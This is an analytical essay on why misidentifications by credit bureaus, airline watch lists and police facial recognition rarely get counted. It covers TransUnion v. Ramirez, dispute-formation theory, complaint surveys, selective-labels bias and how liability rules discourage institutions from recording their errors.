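In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by five votes to four. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires, among other things, a concrete injury. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to lenders had standing to claim that TransUnion's procedures were inaccurate, but the other 6,332 did not. Only Ramirez had standing to sue over the confusing letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened one or been misled by it.

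Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the alerts to defamation, which requires a false statement to reach someone other than its subject. He likened an alert that TransUnion never sent to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. He reasoned that a risk of future harm might justify an order to stop, but not damages for people who had not suffered that harm. Public Citizen's *Supreme Court Limits FCRA Standing in TransUnion v. Ramirez* explains that the majority also held that Congress cannot let uninjured people sue merely to make companies obey "regulatory law".

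Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. He argued that courts had traditionally let people sue over violations of their own legal rights without proving further harm, and that Congress had given each consumer a right to accurate treatment. He wrote that TransUnion's conduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (quoted in Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*).

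Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that an injury must be concrete, but she would have counted a real risk of harm as one. She thought it hardly speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Howe (2021), in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, notes that Kagan expected her approach to produce the same result as Thomas's in nearly every case.

The figures support Kagan's view of the risk. About 23% of the group had a report sent to a lender within seven months, and the false alerts remained after July. Ramirez's lawyers told the jury that they had no figures for later months. Some of the 6,332 may have applied for a loan in August. The majority says a court should compensate those people once a false alert reaches a lender, but they would first have to find out that it had.

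The ruling still gives bureaus a reason to catch errors before sending a report, because most of the liability comes from sending it. But it also makes errors much cheaper. At the jury's rate for statutory damages, the accuracy claim would be worth about $8.1 million for all 8,185 people, but only $1.8 million for the 1,853 whose reports were sent.

Losing the claims over the letters may matter more. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) points out that the disclosure rules exist so that consumers can find and correct errors before a bureau passes them on. A consumer who receives an incomplete file may never learn of the error, and can now claim damages in federal court only by showing that the omission caused harm. Regulators can still enforce the rules, and some state courts may hear cases that federal courts cannot.

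### Why disputes and complaints are not a count

In 2012 Ramirez's lawyers asked TransUnion how many people had requested their own files after it sold a report on them with an alert. The company answered that its systems could not produce the number and that staff would have to compare the records by hand. It did have a count of disputes about the alerts, approximately 493 since February 2010. It estimated then that it had sent about 9,128 letters like the one to Ramirez, though the two sides later agreed on 8,185.

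That is about one dispute for every 17 to 19 letters, although almost every letter probably concerned the wrong person. The true proportion of recipients who complained may be even lower, because the 493 disputes include some from people whom TransUnion told about an alert in other ways after July 2011, and a manager testified that he had not checked whether anyone had disputed more than once.

Disputes also depended on what TransUnion told people. Before 2011 it did not disclose the alerts to consumers, and the product's manager testified that in the years of the Cortez case she knew of no disputes about them. In September 2011 the company began showing alerts to people who looked up their files online. The next month it recorded 59 disputes, a sharp rise, and then the number fell back. A company witness did not know why disputes had risen but accepted that the new format could have been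 the cause.

Some disputes were not about false alerts. The same product manager, who reviewed requests to block alerts until she left in 2010, said most of these requests came from people whose reports showed that they did not match the list, but who disliked seeing it mentioned. So the total left out most of the people TransUnion had misidentified and included some others who had not been misidentified at all.

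Complaints to the federal government raise similar problems on a much larger scale. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which collects them, received roughly 2.7 million about credit and consumer reporting in 2024. People who complain about an incorrect report can choose the label "Information belongs to someone else", and the number who do seems to provide the missing count of misidentifications.

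But the label also fits an account opened by an identity thief, and people may choose it for a debt they have forgotten or don't recognise under a collector's name. Someone with the same wrong entry at all three bureaus may file three complaints, and credit repair firms send large numbers of near-identical complaints for their clients. A rise in the total could therefore mean more mixed files, more fraud or more templated complaints.

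In November 2021 the CFPB issued an opinion that matching people to records by name alone, as happened to Ramirez, does not meet the legal duty of accuracy. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute still imposes that duty, and the Cortez ruling still applies in the states that court covers, but companies elsewhere have less warning of how a regulator would apply the duty. A month before the withdrawal, the agency had tried to dismiss most of its staff, which led to a long court fight.

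The bureaus could distinguish most mixed files from other disputes without waiting for a regulator. When someone says that an account on their file belongs to a stranger, the bureau could compare the identity number and birth date supplied by the lender with that person's own. If both differ, the file is probably mixed. The person is more likely to owe the debt or to be a victim of identity theft if both match.

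## Why do so few victims make the error known?

Few of the people TransUnion wrongly linked to the Treasury's list ever disputed the alert. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives the standard account of why most people who suffer a wrong never complain. It divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps, called naming, blaming and claiming.

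People name an injury when they realise an experience has harmed them. They blame when they hold someone else responsible and believe something could be done about it. They claim when they take the grievance to whoever they blame and ask for a remedy. If the answer is a refusal, a partial offer or a long silence, the claim becomes a dispute.

One of their examples is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers used to take trouble breathing for granted after ten years of installing insulation. They named the injury when they began to see this as a problem, and blamed someone when they held their employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. Only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes, and most drop out in the early stages, before any court or complaints office could hear of them.

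### How misidentified people drop out

It is hard for people to recognize that they have been misidentified when the match happens out of their sight. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on algorithmic accountability, points out that job applicants rejected by an algorithm may not know that an algorithm made the decision. Similarly, if police investigate a man for a week because of a false facial recognition match and then lose interest, he may never learn that he was a suspect.

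Other people, including most travellers whom officers take aside, know that something has gone wrong but can't tell what caused it. They often hear the bad news from an airline clerk or a car salesman, who did not create the list. Even someone in jail may not know that software played a part in the arrest.

According to Felstiner and colleagues, people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. A man with a very common name may put repeated airport delays down to his name. He has noticed the harm, but he doesn't think anyone is at fault, so he sees no reason to complain.

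To make a claim, a person also has to find the right organisation. A falsely matched traveller could try the airline, airport security, the border agency or the redress programme. After a false facial recognition match, the office that runs the software may blame the arresting officer. A lawyer could work out who is responsible, but Felstiner and colleagues cite a 1979 study in which lawyers typically talked clients out of consumer complaints, mostly over fairly small sums. Lawyers would probably discourage a claim over a missed flight too.

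### How often people complain about the police

In the second half of 2008, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, surveyed 57,978 people aged 16 or older about their contacts with police. The results implied that about 574,000 people nationwide had faced force, or the threat of it, in their most recent contact that year. About 84% of them, or 482,000 people, thought the police had acted improperly, and 13.7% of those, or roughly 66,000, filed a complaint.

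The complaint rate was lower for ordinary stops. Langton and Durose used the same survey three years later in *Police Behavior during Traffic and Street Stops, 2011* and found that fewer than 5% of people who thought officers had behaved improperly during a stop complained. People may be more willing to complain about serious mistreatment, which would explain the difference. If so, minor misidentifications, probably the most common kind, are the least likely to produce a complaint.

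Both figures probably overstate how often misidentified people complain. Everyone in these calculations had already noticed the mistreatment and blamed the police for it, so the surveys measure only the last of the three steps. As *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* observes, this kind of research cannot record injuries that people never perceived.

People also seem to overestimate their willingness to complain. In a March 2025 survey for the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which oversees police complaints in England and Wales, 63% of adults there said they would be likely to complain if they were really unhappy with a police officer's behaviour (IOPC, 2025). The bar for complaining was higher in this question than in the American surveys, and the police forces were different, but 63% is still far above the 5% and 14% in those surveys.

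One possible reason is that people doubt a complaint will achieve anything. Only 42% of the respondents were confident that the police deal fairly with complaints. Ba et al. suggest that people who regard oversight as "window dressing" may be much less willing to make the effort.

Other victims meet resistance when they try to report the error. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes a 1991 inquiry into the Los Angeles police, in which a third of the people who had filed complaints said officers had discouraged them. Some had waited for hours or found no Spanish-speaking officer in a heavily Latino area. Others faced threats of defamation suits or immigration consequences. The one-third figure leaves out everyone who gave up before filing.

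Twelve years later, a court-appointed monitor found that the harassment had continued. In one test that Schwartz recounts, an undercover officer posed as a teenager with a complaint. The sergeant dragged out the paperwork until after ten at night, then detained the supposed teenager for breaking curfew.

### Who is least likely to be heard

The American surveys leave out many of the people with the most reason to complain. The 2008 survey did not interview homeless people, people in jail or anyone who could not do an interview in English. The Bureau of Justice Statistics notes that in a separate survey in 2002, about 22% of jail inmates reported force or the threat of it during their arrest. In that year's household survey, about 1.5% of people with police contact did. The household survey would also have missed anyone who was in jail on another person's warrant.

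Experience with the law seems to help people pursue a grievance. Felstiner and colleagues mention a prepaid legal services plan whose new members were more likely to use it if they had consulted a lawyer before. The researchers suspected that inequality has its greatest effect at the naming and blaming stages, where it is hard to see. If they were right, cheaper courts and simpler forms would mainly help people who already know that they have a grievance.

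In the British survey, Black respondents were slightly more likely than others to say they would complain, as were people in middle-class occupations. Confidence in fair treatment varied more between groups. Over three rounds of the survey in 2024 and 2025, 31% of LGBTQ+ respondents were confident that police handle complaints fairly, compared with 42% of heterosexual respondents. But these answers reflect expectations rather than actual complaints, so they can't establish which groups complain least.

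### How small losses become a large one

The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency misidentifies 10,000 people in a year.

| Stage | Share who continue | Cases left | Published cases if nobody dropped out at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming: the person realises something went wrong | 50% | 5,000 | 40 |
| Blaming: they connect it to the agency's mistake | 20% | 1,000 | 100 |
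| Claiming: they complain or sue | 5% | 50 | 400 |
| Publication: the case reaches a court file or a newspaper | 40% | 20 | 50 |

Only 20 of the 10,000 cases become public. Doubling the share of people who continue at any one stage would double that number, but the claim stage has by far the most room for improvement because only 5% of people make a claim. At that rate, no more than 500 cases could become public, even if everyone recognised the error, blamed the agency and had their claim published.

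The published total can't show how many people were misidentified unless we also know what share of victims gets through each step, from noticing the error to being counted. Suppose 20 published cases imply 10,000 misidentifications when 50% of people notice the error. If only 5% noticed and the other shares stayed the same, those 20 cases would imply 100,000. An agency with 100,000 misidentifications could therefore look as careful as one with 10,000, because both would publish 20 cases.

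The total can also change when the number of errors doesn't. If the agency in the table introduced a simple online form and the share of people who complained rose from 5% to 10%, its published cases would double. Something similar may have happened in England and Wales, where police forces logged a record 94,940 complaints in the year to March 2025, 11% more than the year before. When the IOPC released the figures, it said many forces had improved how they handle and record complaints, so the rise is weak evidence that police behaviour had worsened.

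### Why victims rarely organise

Large groups, such as twenty thousand people with the same problem, usually don't campaign together. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, and one person's contribution makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds. A self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

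Misidentified people have even less reason to organise than most groups. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 20,000 travellers a year and each loses $200. Better matching would save travellers $4 million a year. But if someone stopped once has a one-in-ten chance of being stopped again the following year, that person can expect to save only $20. Most of the benefit would go to other people, who do not yet know they will be stopped.

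Victims would also have trouble finding one another. Unlike workers in a factory, who meet every day, two people whom the same software has mistaken for criminals may live a thousand miles apart. Neither has a list of the other victims, and the agency that could compile one has privacy reasons not to share it.

Travellers who share a name with a suspect are the most likely to campaign for reform, because they can expect trouble on every trip. But if the redress programme gives them a number that works, they can fly without delay and no longer gain much from better matching for everyone else. Redress is still worth having, but it probably gives some of the strongest potential campaigners less reason to press for reform.

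Olson allowed that small groups can organise, because each member has a lot at stake. This helps explain why industries with a few large companies lobby so effectively. The three big credit bureaus are much closer to this case than the millions of people in their files. Large groups can also organise if they offer benefits that only members get. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with journals and help in malpractice cases, and its political power grew from that membership.

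Misidentified people have no equivalent association, so they depend mostly on organisations set up for other purposes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged the use of AI. When the harm was tangible and the victims identifiable, those directly affected usually began the challenge. When the harm was spread thinly or hard to attribute, public-interest groups could also act for whole populations. The study included only cases in which identifiable people made specific demands, so it shows who brings challenges but not how often harm goes unchallenged.

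Congleton (2015) argues in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* that politics, technology and culture, as well as group size, determine which groups organise. Social media, for example, has made it much easier for victims to find each other, provided they know what happened to them.

### When a victim is famous

In August 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that airline staff had tried to keep him off flights or put him through extra screening five times in six months. The Los Angeles Times' *Iconic Senator Is Suspicious to Zealous Airport Screeners* reports that a US Airways agent refused to let him board a plane to Washington, a trip he had been making for 42 years. When he asked why his name was on a list, the agent replied, "We can't tell you." A supervisor recognised him and let him board.

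A Homeland Security official later explained that someone with a similar name was on the Selectee List. People on that list are allowed to fly, so the agent had made a second mistake.

Kennedy had advantages few travellers have. His staff called the Department of Homeland Security after each of the last three incidents, and Tom Ridge, who ran the department, rang to apologise. Even with Ridge's help, the problem took several weeks to sort out, according to CBS News' *Ted Kennedy's Airport Adventure*. Kennedy asked at the hearing how average Americans could expect fair treatment if a member of Congress had this much trouble. A department official apologised for "any inconvenience" and said travellers could call an ombudsman.

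The Associated Press' *Top security official apologizes to Sen. Kennedy for airport snafus* (2004) reported that the ACLU had already sued in San Francisco and Seattle to make the government explain how wrongly flagged travellers could get off the lists. Kennedy's testimony brought the problem far more attention but did not produce a total number of wrongly flagged travellers, and GAO still could not find one two years later.

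The attention may have encouraged Congress to set its condition on false positives for Secure Flight. How much Kennedy contributed is hard to know, because the 9/11 Commission had already recommended that the government take over the lists from the airlines.

Publicity sometimes brings out many hidden cases at once. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme about a woman who sued and won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. After the broadcast, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Her success showed viewers that a claim could work, whereas Kennedy's story mainly showed that knowing the head of Homeland Security helped. The calls still did not give a total, because nobody knew how many other affected women had missed the programme or decided not to ring.

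### What class actions can gather

A class action largely avoids the problem Olson described, because one person can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The lawyers usually take their fee from the money they recover for the whole group, so they have a reason to pay for a case that no single member could afford. Sergio Ramirez represented 8,185 people this way, most of whom had probably never heard of him.

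A class action works best when an institution has made the same mistake many times and has records of the people affected. TransUnion had sent everyone in the Ramirez case a similar letter. The known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches would be much harder to combine into one case, because they involved different police departments, witnesses and evidence.

The number of people in a class also depends on how the lawyers and the court define it. The Ramirez class covered only seven months of letters, so it left out anyone TransUnion had falsely flagged before or after. The 8,185 people in the class could be counted because their names were in TransUnion's files, not because they had complained.

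## Why does news of the error not reach those who could record it?

An institution could find its misidentifications without waiting for complaints by following each match through to its outcome, but different parties often hold the information about the match and the outcome. When Kimberlee Williams went to jail in 2021, a bank, three police forces and an unnamed stranger each had part of the explanation. The public did not hear of the case until 2026.

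### How a suggestion became an identification

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone posing as account holders withdrew thousands of dollars from SunTrust bank branches in three Maryland counties. A SunTrust investigator sent a security-camera picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back the name and photograph of Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

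In letters to the three counties' police chiefs, the ACLU (2026) traced what happened next. It wrote on Williams's behalf but quoted the bank's and the detectives' own documents.

| Message | How the sender described the identification | What the sender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bank to Montgomery County police, 3 March 2020 | Facial recognition software "suggested" Williams, and someone compared photographs | Who ran the search, which picture they used, how many other faces the software returned |
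| Bank to Anne Arundel and Prince George's police, 13 March 2020 | The impostor "was recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the earlier case | The use of software |
| Montgomery detective to the court | The bank investigator "developed Williams as the suspect" | The use of software, and a colleague's doubts |
| Prince George's detective to the court | Williams "was recognized from earlier ID Thefts" | Who had recognised her, and how |

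The ACLU found that the Anne Arundel detective copied the bank's sentence word for word into her police report. Anyone who read only the later documents would have assumed that a person had recognised Williams.

On 20 April 2020, one detective emailed colleagues in Montgomery County that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and wanted "a separate verification". He copied in the Anne Arundel detective and a Prince George's sergeant. But his doubt seems to have gone no further. A different Montgomery detective signed the application for charges, and the Prince George's case also went to another detective.

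Detectives in all three counties compared photographs and decided that Williams was the person on camera. None of them checked whether she had been in Maryland, although her public Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma. No one appears to have looked into a name on a fraudulent cheque from one of the thefts, either.

In June 2021, guards at an Oklahoma military base found a Maryland warrant for Williams during a routine identity check. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma and three months in Montgomery County. Her lawyer had several alibi witnesses ready, and Montgomery County prosecutors dropped the case on 14 October. But charges based on the same match were still pending in the other two counties, so officers moved her to a jail in Prince George's County. The last charges were dropped on 17 December. According to Yu and Wessler, the jail released her onto the street with no phone or money,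 halfway across the country from home.

Montgomery's prosecutors were probably the first officials who could have learned that the match was wrong. A call to the other two counties might have saved Williams two months in jail. Any of the police forces could have told the bank, whose investigator could have warned the Crimedex list. The person who ran the search could have told the software's maker. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so. None of the three forces would have had the search in its own logs, because an outsider had run it, according to StateScoop's *ACLU calls for policy review*.

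By the time the ACLU published its letters in April 2026, Williams had missed the deadline to sue for malicious prosecution. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of failures, added her arrest the following month, almost five years after it happened. When The Banner asked the three forces about the case, Montgomery declined to comment because of an active investigation and Prince George's did not answer. Anne Arundel's spokesman said the force corroborates outside tips before applying for charges.

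A 2024 Maryland law bars police from arresting someone on the basis of a match alone. But Montgomery's current policy does not cover searches by outsiders, so an audit of the force's own searches could still miss a case like this one.

### Where the news stops

Most misidentifications cause far less trouble than this, which is one reason they go unrecorded. Once a clerk sees that a traveller's birth date doesn't match, the problem is solved, and GAO found few figures on such corrections. Writing the error down would help nobody in the queue, but it wouldn't take long. At one minute each, logging 200 false flags a day would take staff across a whole country's airlines just over three hours in total.

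Errors that reach a court leave a record, but it may show only how the case ended. The Maryland dockets list Williams's dismissals as *nolle prosequi*, meaning the prosecutor will not pursue the charge. Prosecutors can make the same entry when a witness disappears or the evidence is weak, so a researcher searching the dockets could not distinguish Williams from a guilty person whose charges were dropped.

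Miami's police have logged their facial recognition searches since 2020, which is unusually good practice. According to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), they ran 2,500 searches in four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Of the roughly 130 arrests without a known conviction, some cases were probably still open, and others may have collapsed for reasons unrelated to identity. The totals would be the same whether none of these arrests involved the wrong person or a tenth of them did, which would be about 13 people.

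The county's prosecutors could have found out by reading the files, but they would not commit to reviewing all 186 cases. One told the newspaper it was more important to work on a policy for the future. A better policy may well prevent errors, but the review would have given Miami an error rate for arrests that began with a match, which no American city is known to have published.

A reviewer would have had to clean up the log first, because officers had credited facial recognition with a "Positive ID" in some cases where the victim already knew the suspect. The department explained that officers sometimes used the software to find a known person's social media accounts.

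The software's maker is even further from the outcome. It may know how many searches its customers run, but it can't tell which ones led to wrongful arrests unless somebody tells it whom the police arrested and later cleared. In Florida, many of the police forces that rely on the system don't run it either. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the statewide database, as the ACLU of Florida notes, while police in Jacksonville Beach obtained the warrant for Robert Dillon.

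Vendors can learn the outcome of a search when a case attracts attention. A Clearview AI search in Ohio returned a cartoon and a photograph of the basketball player Michael Jordan among its results. When The Washington Post asked about it, the company's chief legal officer pointed out that the top two results showed the culprit, who had pleaded guilty.

Expungement removes an arrest from a person's record, and with it evidence of the error. There is a good reason for this, because an innocent person should not have to explain an old arrest to every employer. The authorities have expunged Dillon's record, according to WUSF's *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). If every wrongly arrested person had their record expunged, police files would contain hardly any wrongful arrests.

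One recent case is documented partly because expungement failed. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, relied on facial recognition when they arrested a father of two, whom reporters call Nick, for soliciting a child online. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but at least one police report survived. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) includes an image of it. Nick's story became public in September 2026.

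The error is also missing from the prosecutors' "Brady List" of officers whose credibility in court is in doubt. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports a spokesman's explanation that the deputy who led the case is not on the list because it generally covers dishonesty and arrests, not mistakes. That rule is sensible for a list about honesty, but anyone looking for mistaken arrests has to look elsewhere.

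Agencies could protect the victim and still keep the count. Before deleting a record, a clerk could note the month, the tool and that police had the wrong person, but not the name.

### What defendants learn about the search

A defence lawyer has the motive and skill to expose a false match, but can do so only if they know there was a match. For a 2024 investigation, The Washington Post asked more than 100 police departments for records, and 30 supplied arrest reports and warrants covering more than 1,000 cases over four years. Reporters compared these with court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used facial recognition.

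In Miami, police had told only about 12 of the 186 people they arrested. The reporters could not reach everyone, so a few more may have known.

Officers often cited a vaguer source instead of naming the software. In Louisiana, a detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed him to Randal Quran Reid, when the source was a facial recognition search. Reid learned this from his lawyer days after his arrest. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the instruction "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result.

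Such omissions make errors harder to count even when the innocent person goes free. A lawyer who knows about the facial recognition search can ask how good the picture was and which other faces the software returned, but one who doesn't may blame a mistaken witness. If the case then collapses, anyone who later counts it will attribute the error to the witness.

Several departments defended not disclosing their searches. A spokeswoman for police in Pflugerville, Texas, said detectives use many tools and do not list each one in a report. The Coral Springs department said it would reveal the source of a lead if someone asked during a criminal case, but a defendant who has never heard of the search is unlikely to ask. The argument that a match is only a lead has some force when police go on to find fingerprints or stolen goods, but it is much weaker when their only other evidence is an officer's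 opinion that two faces look alike, as in the Williams case.

Clearview's contracts may also encourage omissions. Several bar police from using search results as evidence in court or in any court filing. The company presumably wants to stop officers from treating a match as proof, but a cautious officer could read the clause as a reason not to mention the search in a warrant application.

The Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to give the defence any information that would help to show innocence. Courts disagree on whether this includes information about facial recognition searches. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, whom police had accused of armed robbery, had a right to information about the search that identified him. His lawyer had asked for the algorithm's error rate, the full list of candidates and the qualifications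 of the person who chose among them.

New York City's police had run the search for their New Jersey colleagues, and they refused to hand over the information. Prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga pleaded guilty to robbery after four years in jail awaiting trial. He said he did so to get back to his two children, and he maintains that he is innocent. His case would count as a success for the software in a tally of convictions, and nobody outside the New York police can check the match.

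Disclosure rules can work. Colorado passed a law in 2022 requiring police to disclose their use of facial recognition, and Arvada's police department gave The Washington Post documents showing that it had done so every time since, though this is one department's account of itself. Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after they saw the newspaper's findings.

### When outcomes exist for only some decisions

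Even an institution that recorded every outcome it saw could badly misjudge its software, because many decisions never produce an outcome to record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company whose loan officers approved or refused applications. The company later saw whether approved applicants repaid their loans, but refused applicants had no loan to repay. It could therefore test an algorithm that was stricter than its officers, but not one that would approve people they had refused.

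Doctors call a similar problem verification bias. A test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients then have the definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to work published in 1983.

Suppose facial recognition software gives police 1,000 possible suspects. Officers arrest 200 and drop the other 800 leads without finding out whether the software was right.

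| What officers did | Matches | Right person | Wrong person | Does anyone learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made an arrest | 200 | 180 | 20 | Yes |
| Dropped the lead | 800 | 320 | 480 | No |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | |

- Accuracy among arrests: 180 ÷ 200 = 90%
- Accuracy among all matches: 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50%

The officers rejected most of the bad matches, but the software gets the credit. If a new police chief saw the 90% figure and ordered officers to make arrests on every match, 60% of the 800 additional arrests would be of the wrong person.

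From the arrests alone, the police could conclude only that the software's accuracy is between 18%, if every dropped match was wrong, and 98%, if every one was right. D'Amour describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such limits, which are further apart when more cases lack an outcome. They also show that a randomised trial can measure whether officials make better decisions with an AI system than without one, even if some outcomes are unknown.

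Police could more easily calculate the share of arrests that are of the wrong person, because they wouldn't need to know about the dropped leads. Here that share is 20 in 200, or 10%. But they would need to label every arrest correctly. If five of the 20 innocent people pleaded guilty to get out of jail, the rate would appear to be 7.5%.

Expert judgement can sometimes fill the gaps. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using cases in which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts reach their opinions independently, but it would be risky for facial recognition. Detectives in three counties agreed about Kimberlee Williams, but they had all started from the same match.

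It is safer to keep known and unknown outcomes apart. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to see how they would have recovered without it. The paper uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses where it isn't.

### Do institutions notice misses more than false alarms?

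An institution seems likely to notice its misses and overlook its false alarms, because the misses hurt the institution and the false alarms hurt somebody else. D'Amour points out that a lender sees, and pays for, the bad loans it approves, while a mistaken refusal mainly hurts the applicant. A car dealer who turned away an innocent customer because of a TransUnion alert likewise had little reason to find out whether the alert was right.

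Secure Flight does not fit the pattern, because the Transportation Security Administration measured false positives at airports but had no regular measure of the watch-listed passengers it missed. A wrongly matched passenger stays at the counter until someone deals with the problem, whereas a lender hears nothing more from a rejected borrower.

A miss that led to an attack would get enormous attention. Officials may therefore fear misses much more than false alarms and still have no idea how often misses happen. One attack would show that the system can miss a dangerous person, but not how many others had boarded unnoticed.

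Both kinds of error in police facial recognition can easily go unnoticed. If the software misses the culprit, the crime may stay unsolved, as many crimes do. If it proposes an innocent person, an officer may drop the lead or make an arrest in a case that is later dismissed without explanation.

Innocent prisoners protest, as passengers do at the airline counter, but guilty prisoners protest too, and a passport seldom shows which of them are innocent. An airline clerk can clear a traveller by checking the traveller's identity. When the guards in Oklahoma checked Kimberlee Williams's identity, they correctly found that she was the woman named in the warrant, but this did not show whether she had committed the crime.

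## Does the law reward institutions for not knowing?

Even if an institution learns of its misidentifications, its lawyers may prefer that nobody count them, because a record of past errors can help a later victim prove that the institution knew about a problem and did nothing. If so, the missing counts are partly a rational response to the law. The strength of this explanation depends on the legal rule, because an institution's knowledge is decisive under some rules and almost irrelevant under others.

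### How a count could cost more than it saves

An institution's expected liability is the number of errors it makes, multiplied by the share that lead to a payout and by the average payout. Counting errors can help prevent them, but it can also give victims' lawyers better evidence about the ones that remain.

Suppose an agency misidentifies 100 people a year and pays 2% of them an average of $200,000, and that a record of past errors would double the share of victims who win money. The $200,000 is what a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay Randal Quran Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The other figures are invented.

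| What the agency does | Errors a year | Share that lead to a payout | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no count | 100 | 2% | $400,000 |
| Counts and changes nothing | 100 | 4% | $800,000 |
| Counts and prevents 30 errors | 70 | 4% | $560,000 |
| Counts and prevents 60 errors | 40 | 4% | $320,000 |

If a record doubles the chance of a payout, an agency that prevents 30 errors by counting spares 30 people but still pays more than if it had never counted. It saves money only if it prevents more than half its errors. If a record multiplies the chance of a payout by *k*, the agency has to prevent more than 1 − 1/*k* of its errors to save money. The doubling is only an assumption, however, and under several legal rules a record would have a much smaller effect.

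### Suing a city

A federal law known as Section 1983 lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Employers usually have to pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, but in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) the Supreme Court held that a city has to pay under Section 1983 only if the victim shows that the injury came from the city's own policy, or from a practice so widespread that it amounts to one. Poor training can qualify only if the city's leaders ignored a known or obvious consequence of it, which courts call deliberate indifference.

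John Thompson spent 18 years in a Louisiana prison, 14 of them on death row. New Orleans prosecutors had charged him with a robbery and a murder, and had not given his lawyers a laboratory report showing that the robber had type B blood, while Thompson's was type O. His investigator found the report a month before his scheduled execution. After a second murder trial ended in acquittal, Thompson sued the district attorney's office for failing to train its prosecutors, and a jury awarded him $14 million.

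In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Thompson's award by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a victim ordinarily needs to show a pattern of similar violations. Thompson had pointed out that Louisiana courts overturned four convictions in ten years because the same prosecutors' office had withheld evidence. Thomas answered that none of the four involved blood, a laboratory report or any other physical evidence, so they could not have warned the office about this kind of mistake.

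This rule is the best support for the idea that the law rewards institutions for not knowing. If a police force had a spreadsheet of 40 wrong-person arrests, each labelled as a false facial recognition match, the 41st victim could easily use it to show a pattern. The same 40 cases scattered through unlabelled files would be much harder to use. Counting therefore raises a city's expected liability unless the city acts on what it learns. Retraining officers, for example, would give it a good answer to the charge of indifference.

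A city can also be liable for a pattern of violations its leaders didn't know about but should have. The Court has left open a narrow exception for training needs so obvious that no pattern is necessary, such as teaching armed officers when they may shoot. According to SCOTUSblog, the four dissenters thought Thompson had proved deliberate indifference without a pattern. Victims can sometimes document a pattern themselves, as civil rights lawyers tried to do in Denver by counting more than 500 mistaken jailings.

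### Suing an officer

A victim can sue the officer as well as the city. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. A department's error rate usually has little bearing on whether they did, so counting errors barely changes the officer's expected liability. But an officer who had read an audit showing that half of all matches were wrong would find it harder to defend an arrest based on an unchecked match.

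What the officer knew about the suspect matters much more. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking she did not commit, and she spent ten hours in jail. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy found this "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the lawsuit (Insurance Journal, 2025). Levy ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds police need for an arrest.

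The officer also did not immediately know of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer argued that investigators should have looked further, and planned to appeal.

In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon's lawyers allege that the officer who sought his arrest knew several facts in his favour and left them out of the warrant application, including the fruitless number-plate search, the poor quality of the picture and Dillon's distinctive features. If the officer had never run that search, Dillon's claim would be weaker, because the officer would have had less to leave out. An officer who thinks only about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to look for evidence that could clear a suspect.

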